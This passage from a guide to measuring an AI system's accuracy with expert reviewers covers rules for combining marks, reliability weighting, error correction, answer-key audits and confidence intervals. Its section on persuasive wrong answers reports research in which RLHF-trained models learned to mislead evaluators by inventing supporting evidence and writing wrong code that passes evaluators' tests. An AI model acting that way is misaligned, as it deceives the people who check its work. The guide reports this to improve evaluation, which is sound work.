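| Two experts, one acceptance is enough | almost 100% | 49% |
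| Majority of three experts | almost 100% | 78% |

A hospital checking drug doses may want the strict rule, since a false alarm wastes some time but a missed error could injure a patient. A majority vote nearly eliminates false alarms but catches only slightly more errors than one expert would. A majority vote also depends on the experts being equally good and not making the same mistakes.

If a third expert marks only the answers on which the first two disagree, the final marks are the same as if all three had voted on everything, because a third vote can't change the result where the first two agree. In the running example this takes ten extra marks instead of 100. The third expert must mark blind for this to hold, because an adjudicator who first reads the earlier marks or a proposed answer is reviewing someone else's judgement. *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether LLMs make decisions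 that fit a character, had three experts choose the best of four options on 176 questions without seeing the answer key. All three chose the keyed option on 157. A fourth expert settled the other 19 by comparing the keyed option with the alternatives, and upheld the key every time. Because of that method, those 19 confirmations are weaker evidence than the 157.

Averaging counts each split as half right, which gives 87%. This estimates how often one of the two experts, picked at random, would accept an answer. That is reasonable if users would otherwise have consulted a single specialist, but the developers can't use the figure to decide which of the ten answers to fix.

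Discussion works well when a disagreement comes from an oversight. If one tax adviser missed a paragraph of the guidance, the other can point to it and resolve the disagreement. The reviewers in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) first examined each case independently, then settled their differences by referring to the text and the written instructions, and recorded their reasons. This method assumes that the better argument wins, but if one expert manages the other or speaks with more confidence, the other may give way without being persuaded, and the two will be recorded as agreeing.

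People also tend to accept a colleague's verdict when they can see it. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), second reviewers saw the whole of the first review before accepting or editing it. They accepted 673 of 800 reviews unchanged, including all 343 in three of the batches. This may be because the first reviews were excellent or because the second reviewers deferred to them, and the study's design can't separate the two explanations.

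A few precautions can help keep the junior expert from deferring to the senior one. Both write down their reasons before they meet, the junior expert speaks first, and anyone who changes a mark names the fact or passage that changed it. The coordinator can then count how often each expert's original mark was kept. If the two were equally likely to be right, the senior expert's mark would be kept in nine or more of ten disagreements only about 1% of the time. The senior expert may know more, though, so a lopsided count is a reason to reread what both experts wrote.

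### Weighting experts by reliability

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight each expert by an estimated reliability without knowing any of the correct marks in advance. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for boredom, confusion and similar states, describes it as a loop. Applied to marks of right and wrong, it runs as follows:

1. Guess the correct mark for each answer from the marks it received, for example by majority vote.
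2. Compare each expert's marks with these guesses, and calculate how often that expert accepts right answers and catches wrong ones.
3. Work out the correct marks again, giving more weight to experts with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

The third step calculates the probability that each answer is right. It starts from the odds that any answer is right, say 85 to 15, and multiplies them by a ratio for each expert. The ratio is the expert's chance of giving their verdict (accept or reject) to a right answer, divided by their chance of giving the same verdict to a wrong one.

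Suppose expert A accepts 98% of right answers and catches 90% of wrong ones, while B and C each accept 90% and catch 50%. A rejects an answer that B and C accept. If 85% of all answers are right, the odds that this one is right are (85/15) × (0.02/0.90) × (0.90/0.50) × (0.90/0.50) = 0.41, or a probability of 29%. A majority vote would pass the answer even though it is probably wrong, because A's rejection is stronger evidence than the other two experts' acceptances combined.

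*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when raters have different patterns of error. It depends on two strong assumptions, described in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021): each rater behaves consistently throughout, and raters' errors are independent of one another given the correct mark. If three experts all learned the same outdated rule, the calculation will count their agreement as evidence of reliability. The basic model also ignores the difficulty of the items, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes. The GLAD extension adds a difficulty for each item, but 100 answers with two or three marks each provide very little data for estimating it.

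With only two experts, the method can't determine the accuracy, because it has to estimate five quantities (the share of right answers and two error rates for each expert) from a table of marks that supplies only three independent numbers. The marks in the running example, with five splits in each direction, exactly fit a true accuracy of 80% if each expert accepts 99.6% of right answers and catches 63% of wrong ones. They fit a true accuracy of 90% equally well if each expert accepts 95% of right answers and catches 88% of wrong ones.

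Outside information can break the tie. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with two LLM raters and anchored it with 400 human labels. *VGGSounder* (2025), which relabelled a set of video clips, anchored it on a trusted subset with five independent labels per clip. It also gave its in-house experts a large starting weight, so their labels counted heavily from the first round. That may be sensible, but the analysts then supply part of the reliability estimate themselves. Most organisations with two experts and 100 answers will do better to spend the effort on adjudicating ten disagreements.

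### When a split is real

All these methods assume that every answer has a correct mark. Some researchers object that competent experts differ for good reasons on certain questions, and that forcing a verdict destroys information. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five specialists reviewed findings about a set of COBOL programs. All five gave a decision on 18 of the findings, but they were unanimous on only six, and agreement was barely better than chance. A majority vote would still have given a verdict on all 18, hiding how much the specialists disagreed. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), 19 outside experts checked the benchmark's classifications of conversations, and the paper suggests that some of the benchmark's criteria may be inherently contentious.

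Two projects have left such cases open. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) based its main analysis on both reviewers' original ratings and left the disagreements to be settled later. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert-level knowledge. They released 689 as "uncertain", each with the source of the uncertainty and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. Unresolved disagreement between experts was one reason for the label.

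Labelling items "disputed" also has drawbacks. The person who asked the question still has to act on the answer, and people can use the label to avoid thinking about an item. The marking guide can prevent much of the disagreement. Under the definition of correctness given earlier, an answer fails if it presents a disputed point as settled. Two cardiologists who follow different guidelines can therefore agree on a mark, because they are judging whether a reader would learn from the answer that guidelines differ.

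A few disagreements will remain after this test, and the organisation should report them. If four of the seven answers that adjudication marked wrong were really in dispute, it can report 85 right, 11 wrong and 4 disputed, and give the accuracy as 85% to 89%, depending on whether the disputed answers count as wrong or right.

For the running example, a written rule could combine these ideas. A third expert marks the ten answers on which the first two disagreed, mixed with 20 on which they agreed, without knowing which are which. For each of the ten disagreements, the third expert then reads the first two experts' written reasons and gives a final mark, citing a source. The third expert may choose "disputed" only if a current authority supports each side. The original marks are kept unchanged because they are needed to calculate agreement measures such as kappa. Marking the 20 extra answers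 takes five hours and gives a first look at errors the first two experts share.

### Correcting for errors the experts share

A rule for settling disagreements cannot correct the error when both experts accept a wrong answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) shows that unanimous errors can be common, though it studied AI answers rather than experts' marks. On three sets of medical questions, 13% to 22% of the answers on which all eight AI attempts agreed were wrong. On a much harder set, 79% were wrong.

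If the organisation can estimate how often its experts err, it can correct the accuracy. Call the true accuracy p, the chance that the experts accept a right answer a, and the chance that they catch a wrong one d. Accepted answers are either right answers that the experts accepted or wrong ones that they missed:

observed accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − d).

Solving for p gives

true accuracy = (observed accuracy + d − 1) / (a + d − 1).

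Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct a count of infections for an imperfect test. With an observed accuracy of 0.85, a = 0.98 and d = 0.70, the formula gives a corrected accuracy of 0.55 / 0.68 = 0.81. Out of 100 answers, about 81 were right, and the experts accepted about 79 of those and 6 of the 19 wrong ones.

Dividing by 0.68 also widens the confidence interval by a factor of 1/0.68, or about 1.5, so the range of 77% to 91% becomes 69% to 89%. Putting "81 out of 100" into the usual formula instead gives an interval that is too narrow.

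The result depends heavily on d. The table keeps the observed accuracy at 85% and a at 0.98.

| Share of wrong answers caught (d) | Corrected accuracy | Interval wider by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 85% | 1.1 |
| 0.80 | 83% | 1.3 |
| 0.70 | 81% | 1.5 |
| 0.60 | 78% | 1.7 |
| 0.50 | 73% | 2.1 |

At d = 0.90, the two kinds of error cancel. Both a and d must describe the whole procedure, including adjudication, because that is what produced the 85%. If the observed accuracy is higher than a, the formula returns a figure above 100%, which suggests that a is too low or that the observed accuracy was high by chance.

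### Planted errors and deeper reviews

The coordinator can estimate d by planting errors. This means taking answers that a careful check has shown to be right, putting an error in each, such as an out-of-date threshold or a missing exception for trusts, and mixing them with the real items. The experts should know that the set contains some test items, but not which ones. The coordinator can estimate a in the same way, using verified answers left unchanged. None of these test items count towards accuracy.

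Planted errors must resemble the system's own mistakes. A wrong decimal point is easier to spot than a plausible misreading of the law, so using crude errors overstates how well the experts catch real ones. Real failures from an earlier version or from user complaints work better, provided the experts haven't seen them. Too many planted errors will make the experts wary, and they will mark more strictly than usual.

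Reviewing twenty planted errors takes each expert about five hours and still leaves a lot of doubt about d. If the experts catch 14 of them, d is 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.85. At those two limits, the formula gives accuracies of 72% and 84%. If the coordinator also estimates a from 50 verified answers, of which the experts accept 49, the standard interval around the corrected accuracy of 81% extends about 13 points either side, compared with 7 for the uncorrected interval.

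The alternative is a deeper second review of real items. Another specialist, with more time and all the sources, re-marks all 15 rejected answers and a random 30 of the 85 accepted ones. If 2 of the 15 rejected answers turn out to be right and 2 of the 30 accepted ones wrong, then about 6 of all 85 accepted answers are likely to be wrong, and the corrected total is 85 − 6 + 2 = 81. This method tests the experts on the system's real mistakes rather than planted imitations. But 2 errors in 30 are consistent with an error rate from 2% to 21%, or between 2 and 18 of the 85 accepted answers. A good system gives few wrong answers, so d will always be hard to estimate precisely in a small validation. The method also depends on the deeper review being correct.

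The review has to include accepted answers as well as rejected ones. If the specialist had reviewed only the 15 rejections, the total would have risen to 87, whereas the evidence from both groups suggests 81.

### How often experts and answer keys are wrong

Several recent audits show that even carefully prepared reference answers contain many errors. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, along with the physicists' own solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. At first, the best AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, seemed to have failed several of them. When the researchers went back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution matched the agent's. The agent's final score was 49 out of 50. Two of the problems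 also did not fully specify their conventions, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

Humanity's Last Exam has had the most scrutiny. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a review in which experts spent three to five minutes on each question and did not have to solve it. FutureHouse, a non-profit lab that builds AI research agents, later checked the chemistry and biology questions against published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading and released a smaller vetted set. Phan and colleagues then ran their own check, in which experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough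 to fail a question, so the rule for combining marks affected the error rate here too. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

Zhai and colleagues produced their refined version by confirming 668 questions without changes and revising another 1,143. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs to each flawed question, and other experts chose between the repairs or combined them. Seven leading models of the time scored roughly 8 to 12 points higher on the refined version than on the original.

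In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics tests. Most of the apparent model errors they examined were faults in the question, the answer key or the automatic grader. One grader gave no credit for an expression algebraically identical to the reference answer. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit.

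However, for this test and three of the others, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The number of questions fell from 202 to 116, while the average number the model got right fell only from about 96 to about 91. The score rose because it was calculated over fewer questions. Many of the removals were justified, but the audit could not find questions where the model and the answer key shared the same error.

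Some audits check questions that models answered correctly as well as those they missed. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, sent the 20 questions that the fewest models had solved and 20 that all 21 models had solved for a second review. *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the answer keys of 612 medical questions, including 60 random ones that all twelve models in the study had answered correctly. The auditor was not told which questions these were. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, checked every objection, and 125 objections stood, none of them among the 60. However, finding no errors in 60 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%, and clinicians have not yet reviewed the objections.

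Disagreement between models and an answer key is a good way to find errors in the key, but it misses many of them. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study of 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. On 69 questions, twelve models all gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers could resolve 63 of these, and the key was wrong in every one. But of 85 wrong keys already known from an expert review, only 34 had been opposed by all twelve models. An organisation can use another model to suggest which accepted answers to recheck, but it needs a random sample to estimate how many are wrong.

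### Persuasive wrong answers

Experts also make more mistakes when a wrong answer is well argued. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people approve of. They gave evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage, along with its supporting argument. The evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it, although the model was hardly more accurate. With a different training signal, the share rose from 47% to 70%. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

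These were small models that are now out of date, and most of the evaluators were teachers, writers, editors or students working under time pressure. But in Friedman and colleagues' 2026 experiment, professionals still caught only about half of an LLM's wrong conclusions at best. Neither experiment tested specialists marking in their own field, who should do better, but both suggest that assuming a d of 0.70 is not pessimistic.

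A change in how persuasive a system's answers are can look like a change in accuracy. Suppose a new version is right 81% of the time, like the old one, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so d, the share of them that experts catch, falls from 0.70 to 0.50. Measured accuracy then rises from 85% to 89%. A team should therefore estimate d again for each major version, using planted errors written in that version's style.

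### When the system knows more than the expert

Expert marking depends on the expert being the better judge, and in theoretical physics that is no longer a safe assumption. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems, and the best agent solved all but one.

Suppose a system is right 98% of the time, and its experts accept 95% of right answers and catch 80% of wrong ones. The experts will reject about 6.5% of its answers, and three-quarters of those rejections will be mistaken. Even a perfect system would score only 95%, so the experts' marks can't show improvement beyond that score, and raw accuracy near it mostly reflects the experts' errors.

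The marks still have some uses. They show how often a qualified professional would accept the system's answers, which matters to an organisation whose staff must defend those answers to clients. Experts can also recognise many faults in an answer they could not have written, such as a citation that doesn't support its claim or a missing warning. And a rejection with a written reason prompts an investigation into whether the system or the expert made the mistake, as it did in the physics study.

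Sources help because an expert who can't judge a claim from memory can often judge whether a cited page supports it. But a persuasive system may cite only the pages that favour its answer, so the expert should also look for evidence against that answer. *Unanimously Wrong* tested a version of this by showing AI models retrieved counter-evidence to unanimous answers. The models changed 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the correct ones.

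A worked derivation lets the expert check one step at a time. Reading it may not be enough, however. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) notes that experts often have to do a long calculation themselves before they can see the error. That takes time, and three to five minutes per question was too little for Humanity's Last Exam. If the organisation can't afford a full working of every answer, it can pay for full workings of a random 20 or 30 and use the results to estimate a and d.

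The best check doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. An engineer can run the program or measure the part, and a tax adviser can ask the tax authority for a ruling. Such tests have to be thorough. In the programming half of Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators could run the code and wrote their own tests, but the pilot group had averaged only 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, the model produced more incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

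## What an accuracy from about one hundred answers means

Even if the experts' final marks are all correct and the system answered 85 of the 100 questions properly, the organisation still wants to know how the system will do on the thousands of questions nobody has asked it yet. The usual confidence intervals assume that the 100 questions are a random sample and that each answer is right or wrong independently of the others. If both assumptions hold, the choice of formula changes the interval only slightly for a score of 85 but substantially for a score of 100. If the answers are not independent, treating them as if they were usually causes a bigger error than choosing the wrong formula.

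### The standard interval and its weak step

Score each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If the system's true accuracy is p, one score has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured accuracy typically falls from the true one. Nobody knows p, so the textbook method uses the measured accuracy in its place:

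standard error = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.036, or 3.6 points.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. About 95% of the area under that curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the standard 95% interval is 85% plus or minus 7.0 points, or 78.0% to 92.0%.

The standard interval is weak because it uses the measured accuracy in place of p. If the true accuracy were 78%, the standard error would be 4.1 points, and a score of 85% would be only 1.7 standard errors away, which is not unusual. If the true accuracy were 92%, the standard error would be 2.7 points, and the same score would be 2.6 standard errors away, which is rare. The standard interval is therefore too high when the score is high, and here both limits should be lower than 78% and 92%.

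### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals

In 1927 Edwin Wilson published an interval that avoids this problem by using the standard error that belongs to each possible true accuracy. The Wilson interval contains every p for which the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 of p's own standard errors. If s is the measured accuracy and z is 1.96, the ends of the interval are

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

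For 85 right answers out of 100, the Wilson interval is (0.869 ± 0.073) / 1.038, or 76.7% to 90.7%. It extends 8.3 points below the score and 5.7 above it. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains that the centre of the interval is what the accuracy would be after adding about four imaginary items, half of them right. The Agresti-Coull interval simplifies the calculation by adding two right answers and two wrong ones, then applying the standard formula to 87 out of 104, which gives 76.5% to 90.8%.

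The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. Its lower end is the true accuracy at which a score of 85 or more would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the true accuracy at which a score of 85 or less would have the same chance. The interval covers the true accuracy in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever that accuracy is, but it is usually wider than it needs to be.

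A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each accuracy was before the test. Under a uniform prior, every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. After 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones, the updated plausibilities follow a Beta(86, 16) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. If one accepts the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in this particular interval, which can't be said of intervals from the other methods.

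| Right out of 100 | Standard | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 78.0 to 92.0 | 76.7 to 90.7 | 76.5 to 91.4 | 76.7 to 90.7 |
| 90 | 84.1 to 95.9 | 82.6 to 94.5 | 82.4 to 95.1 | 82.5 to 94.4 |
| 95 | 90.7 to 99.3 | 88.8 to 97.8 | 88.7 to 98.4 | 88.8 to 97.8 |
| 100 | 100 to 100 | 96.3 to 100 | 96.4 to 100 | 96.4 to 100 |

### Perfect and nearly perfect scores

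The standard interval is unreliable when accuracy is close to 100%. With 97 to 99 right answers out of 100, its upper end exceeds 100%, and with 100 it has no width, which wrongly implies that one perfect test proves the system never errs. *LatentMD* (2026), a test of formatting failures in machine-written text, uses Wilson intervals for this reason. For 180 successes in 180 attempts, it compares a standard interval of 100% to 100% with a Wilson interval of 97.9% to 100%.

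For a test with no errors, the rule of three is easier to remember than the formulas. If n items contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A system with error rate e gets n independent items right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. After 100 correct answers out of 100, the error rate could still be 3%. The rule puts the whole 5% risk on one side, so its lower limit of 97% accuracy is slightly higher than the lower limits in the table. To support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, an organisation needs about 300 items with no errors.

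### How often the intervals contain the true accuracy

An interval method's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which its interval contains the true value. Researchers can check it by simulating tests of systems whose true accuracy they have set. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%. For each, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well.

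The bootstrap fails here because it only redraws samples from the existing marks. With 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones, the middle 95% of the redrawn accuracies runs from 78% to 92%, the same as the standard interval. If all 100 answers are right, every redrawn sample is perfect too, so the interval again has no width.

Two later simulation studies reached similar conclusions. Anglin varied the sample size from 10 to 250 and found that when there were fewer than 50 items and the true accuracy was high, the standard interval's coverage often fell below 90%, sometimes to 60% or less. Arawjo tested intervals on simulated data and on random subsets of large benchmarks in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), and recommends Wilson for right-or-wrong marks and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. The bootstrap can still be useful for measures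 that have no formula like Wilson's. Anglin corrects it by adding a few imaginary items before resampling, and tested this correction on F1, a score that combines two kinds of error.

The case for the standard method is that it works well when its assumptions hold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for language-model evaluations with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that it is usually sufficient in those conditions, but they argue that it is hard to tell in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large sets.

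For 100 items, we can settle how much this matters by calculating the coverage exactly.

| True accuracy | Coverage of standard interval | Coverage of Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| 95% | 87.7% | 96.6% |
| 98% | 86.6% | 94.9% |

The two methods do equally well at a true accuracy of exactly 85%, but this is partly a coincidence. The number of right answers must be a whole number, so coverage jumps as the true accuracy changes. At 85.1%, the Wilson interval's coverage is already 95.0%. The two intervals differ by only 1.3 percentage points at each end, and a decision that depends on a difference that small needs more than 100 items.

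When the true accuracy is 95%, the difference is serious, and nearly all of the standard interval's errors are overestimates. A system with that accuracy scores 98 or more in about 12% of validations, and the standard interval then lies entirely above the true value. An organisation that relies on it will sometimes be confident that a system is better than it is. The Wilson interval is the sensible default because it needs nothing extra and works across the whole range.

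The Bayesian interval is equally good, but the organisation has to defend its choice of prior. A uniform prior treats 10% accuracy as being as likely as 90%, which few people would believe of a finished product. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated systems whose true accuracies clustered around 83%, the uniform prior made the intervals too wide on small sets, but the effect faded fairly quickly as the sets grew. A prior based on last year's results would give a narrower interval, but it would also let the organisation's expectations influence the result.

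### Benchmark and generalised accuracy

So far, "true accuracy" has meant generalised accuracy rather than benchmark accuracy, which covers only the exact questions in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) formally defines both. It is the full version of the NIST guidance mentioned earlier.

Benchmark accuracy is the right target for a fixed list of questions, such as the emergency queries that a hospital requires each new version to handle. In nearly every validation of a helpdesk or advice system, the questions represent a wider set, so the target should be generalised accuracy. That figure is meaningful only if somebody can define the wider set, which is easy for questions drawn from a log and much harder for questions that experts wrote.

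The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy changes the width of the interval. Suppose the system always gets 80 of the 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 10 right half the time. Its benchmark accuracy is 85%, and a single run can differ from this only by chance on the 10 unreliable questions. The margin (the distance from the estimate to either end of the 95% interval) is about 3.1 points. For generalised accuracy, the margin is 7.0 points, because another 100 questions might include more or fewer that the system can't answer.

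An organisation that asks each question once can't calculate the smaller margin, because it doesn't know which questions are unreliable. If it uses the ordinary formula for benchmark accuracy, the interval will be too wide. NIST demonstrates this with results from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and notes that some pairs of LLMs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A supplier can therefore show that its system beat a rival on one set of questions without showing that it would do so on another.

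Keller and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model, on 22 LLMs and three benchmarks. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system. Its intervals for generalised accuracy were narrower, but it requires more assumptions. The difficulty estimates can also help reveal faulty questions. If only one system answers 100 questions once each, there is too little data for this kind of model to help much.

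### Asking the same question again

Repeating the questions seems a cheap way to get more data, since the system can produce 500 answers almost as easily as 100. Miller's formula shows how much it helps. If the system answers each of n questions K times,

variance of accuracy = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n.

Results vary within a question because the system can answer the same question differently each time, and repetition averages this variance out. Results vary between questions because some are harder for the system than others. Repetition doesn't reduce this second variance, because the system will keep getting a question wrong if it can't answer it.

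In the example with 10 unreliable questions, the variance between questions is 0.1025 and the average variance within a question is 0.025. The table compares two ways to use 500 marks.

| Design | Answers to mark | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, asked once | 100 | 3.1 points | 7.0 points |
| 100 questions, asked five times | 500 | 1.4 points | 6.4 points |
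| 500 questions, asked once | 500 | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |

Asking the 100 questions a thousand times each would still leave a margin of 6.3 points for generalised accuracy. If experts have to mark every answer, new questions are a much better use of their time. It may still be worth repeating about 20 questions to see how consistent the system is, because getting different answers to the same question on different days is a problem for users that the average accuracy doesn't show.

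Repeating questions helps more when a system's answers to the same question vary a lot. Miller gives an example in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two-thirds of the variance comes from differences between repeated answers to the same question. Asking every question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times halves it.

An organisation should test the system at the temperature it will use in service. Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the system's choice of words, and Miller advises against lowering it as a shortcut unless the low setting is the one under study. In one of Miller's examples, a true-or-false test, removing the randomness triples the variance between questions, because questions the system used to get right some of the time become always right or always wrong. In another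 example, it raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

Repeating questions does the most harm when an analyst counts every answer as a separate item. In the five-times design, the usual formula with n = 500 gives a margin of 3.1 points, less than half the true 6.4. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) avoids this mistake in an extreme case, an experiment with one written scenario and 30 responses per condition. When all 30 responses had the feature being measured, the Wilson interval ran from 88.6% to 100%. The paper states that its intervals describe only the variation within a condition and can't support conclusions about other scenarios.

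### Items that share a source

Answers to different questions can also be right or wrong together. If five questions concern the same badly scanned document, the system may get all five wrong for the same reason. The same can happen with questions from one user, questions about one tax rule, or rewordings of one question.

The loss of information depends on the size of each cluster and on the intraclass correlation, which here measures how alike the results within a cluster are. It is 0 if items from one document are no more alike than items from different documents, and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. For clusters of equal size, the design effect is

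design effect = 1 + (items per cluster − 1) × correlation.

The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. For 20 documents with five questions each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 100 items carry as much information as about 45 independent ones.

| Source of the 100 items | Effective sample size | Margin at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
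| 100 documents, 1 question each | 100 | 7.0 points |
| 50 documents, 2 questions each | 77 | 8.0 points |
| 20 documents, 5 questions each | 45 | 10.4 points |
| 10 documents, 10 questions each | 27 | 13.5 points |

Writing more questions about the same documents soon adds little precision. With 20 documents and a correlation of 0.3 between results on the same document, the effective sample size stays below 20/0.3, or about 67, however many questions each document has.

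Miller calculated margins with and without an allowance for clustering, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for clustering made the margin about three times as wide, so the questions carried roughly a ninth of the information that the same number of independent questions would. On MGSM, which consists of the same mathematics questions in several languages, the margin was nearly twice as wide. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% wider. Because the effect varies so much, an organisation has to estimate the correlation from its own marks, by comparing how much accuracy varies between documents with how much it varies within them. With 20 documents the estimate will be rough, so it makes sense to try a higher value as well.

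The analyst adjusts the Wilson interval by replacing n with the effective sample size. For the 20 documents, this gives an interval of 71.9% to 92.6%. Anglin recommends a further correction for having few clusters, which widens the interval to 70.9% to 92.9%. In one of Anglin's simulations, with 20 people who had each written about 30 texts, the correction raised the coverage of the similar Agresti-Coull interval from 93.0% to 94.7%.

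Bowyer and colleagues simulated small clustered sets and found that only a Bayesian model of the clusters achieved the right coverage, while Miller's clustered standard errors did not. They did not test a Wilson interval with an effective sample size, so their results don't conflict with Anglin's. But Anglin's simulations used a correlation of only about 0.1, and the Wilson method may do worse when items are more alike.

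The adjustment is unnecessary if the documents are the whole collection. Suppose a company's assistant answers questions from 20 policy manuals and will never use any others. If the company draws five questions at random from each manual, it has a stratified sample that includes every manual the assistant will use. Anglin makes the same distinction for texts by different people, asking whether anyone will apply the system to people outside the sample.

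Repeated answers to the same question can add much less information than their number suggests. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions about a German guideline on mouth cancer to six systems, three times each, and three experts rated all 900 responses. The researchers had calculated that they needed 108 observations per system, and they had 150 by counting every repeat. But the calculation assumed independent observations, and differences between questions accounted for 71% of the variance in the accuracy ratings. With three answers per question and a correlation of at least 0.71 between answers to the same question, the 150 observations for each system were equivalent to no more than about 62 independent ones.

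Vollmer and colleagues acknowledged the assumption and repeated the analysis with a model that allowed for the clustering. The differences between systems remained, partly because every system had answered the same questions, so hard questions lowered all the scores together. An estimate of a single system's accuracy still depends on how hard the chosen questions were.

### Topics with only a few questions

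Organisations want to know where the system is weak, so they split the 100 items by topic. If the system gets 9 out of 10 pension questions right, the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%. For 7 out of 10 on inheritance tax, it runs from 40% to 89%. With these results, the system could be better on either topic.

Comparing scores across many topics makes false patterns likely. Suppose the 100 items cover ten topics with ten questions each, and the system's true accuracy is 85% on every topic. The chance that at least one topic will score 6 or lower is still 40%, and the chance that at least one will score 10 is 89%. A manager who sees both scores in a chart will probably start planning improvements to the lowest-scoring topic, even though the system is equally accurate on all ten.

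Vollmer and colleagues used 50 questions to cover 17 parts of the guideline, with two to four questions on each, and describe the results for each part as exploratory. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. That cut-off is partly a matter of judgement, but most topic breakdowns of a 100-item validation would not meet it.

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partial remedy called an empirical Bayes estimate. It is a weighted average of a topic's own score, which is unbiased but very noisy with only ten questions, and a prediction based on the system's results on other topics, which is steadier but may be wrong for this one. The topic's own score gets more weight when the topic has more questions. On several datasets, the estimate was more precise than either the score or the prediction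 alone, and its confidence intervals were narrower than those from the topic's own score, with close to the stated coverage.

The pull toward the prediction can be strong. As a simplification, suppose the prediction for every topic is the overall accuracy of 85%, and the topics' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points around it. A topic's own score on ten questions then gets a weight of only 16%, so 9 out of 10 becomes an estimate of 86%, and 6 out of 10 becomes 81%. With 100 questions on a topic, its own score would get a weight of 66%.

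These estimates are better on average, but they can hide low accuracy on an important topic. If the system is right only 60% of the time on children's doses, ten questions won't be enough to show it, and the estimate will be pulled up towards the accuracy on other topics. There is no good substitute for more questions on a topic where errors are dangerous.

### How many items a given margin needs

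The formula for the standard interval can be turned round for planning:

number of items = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin².

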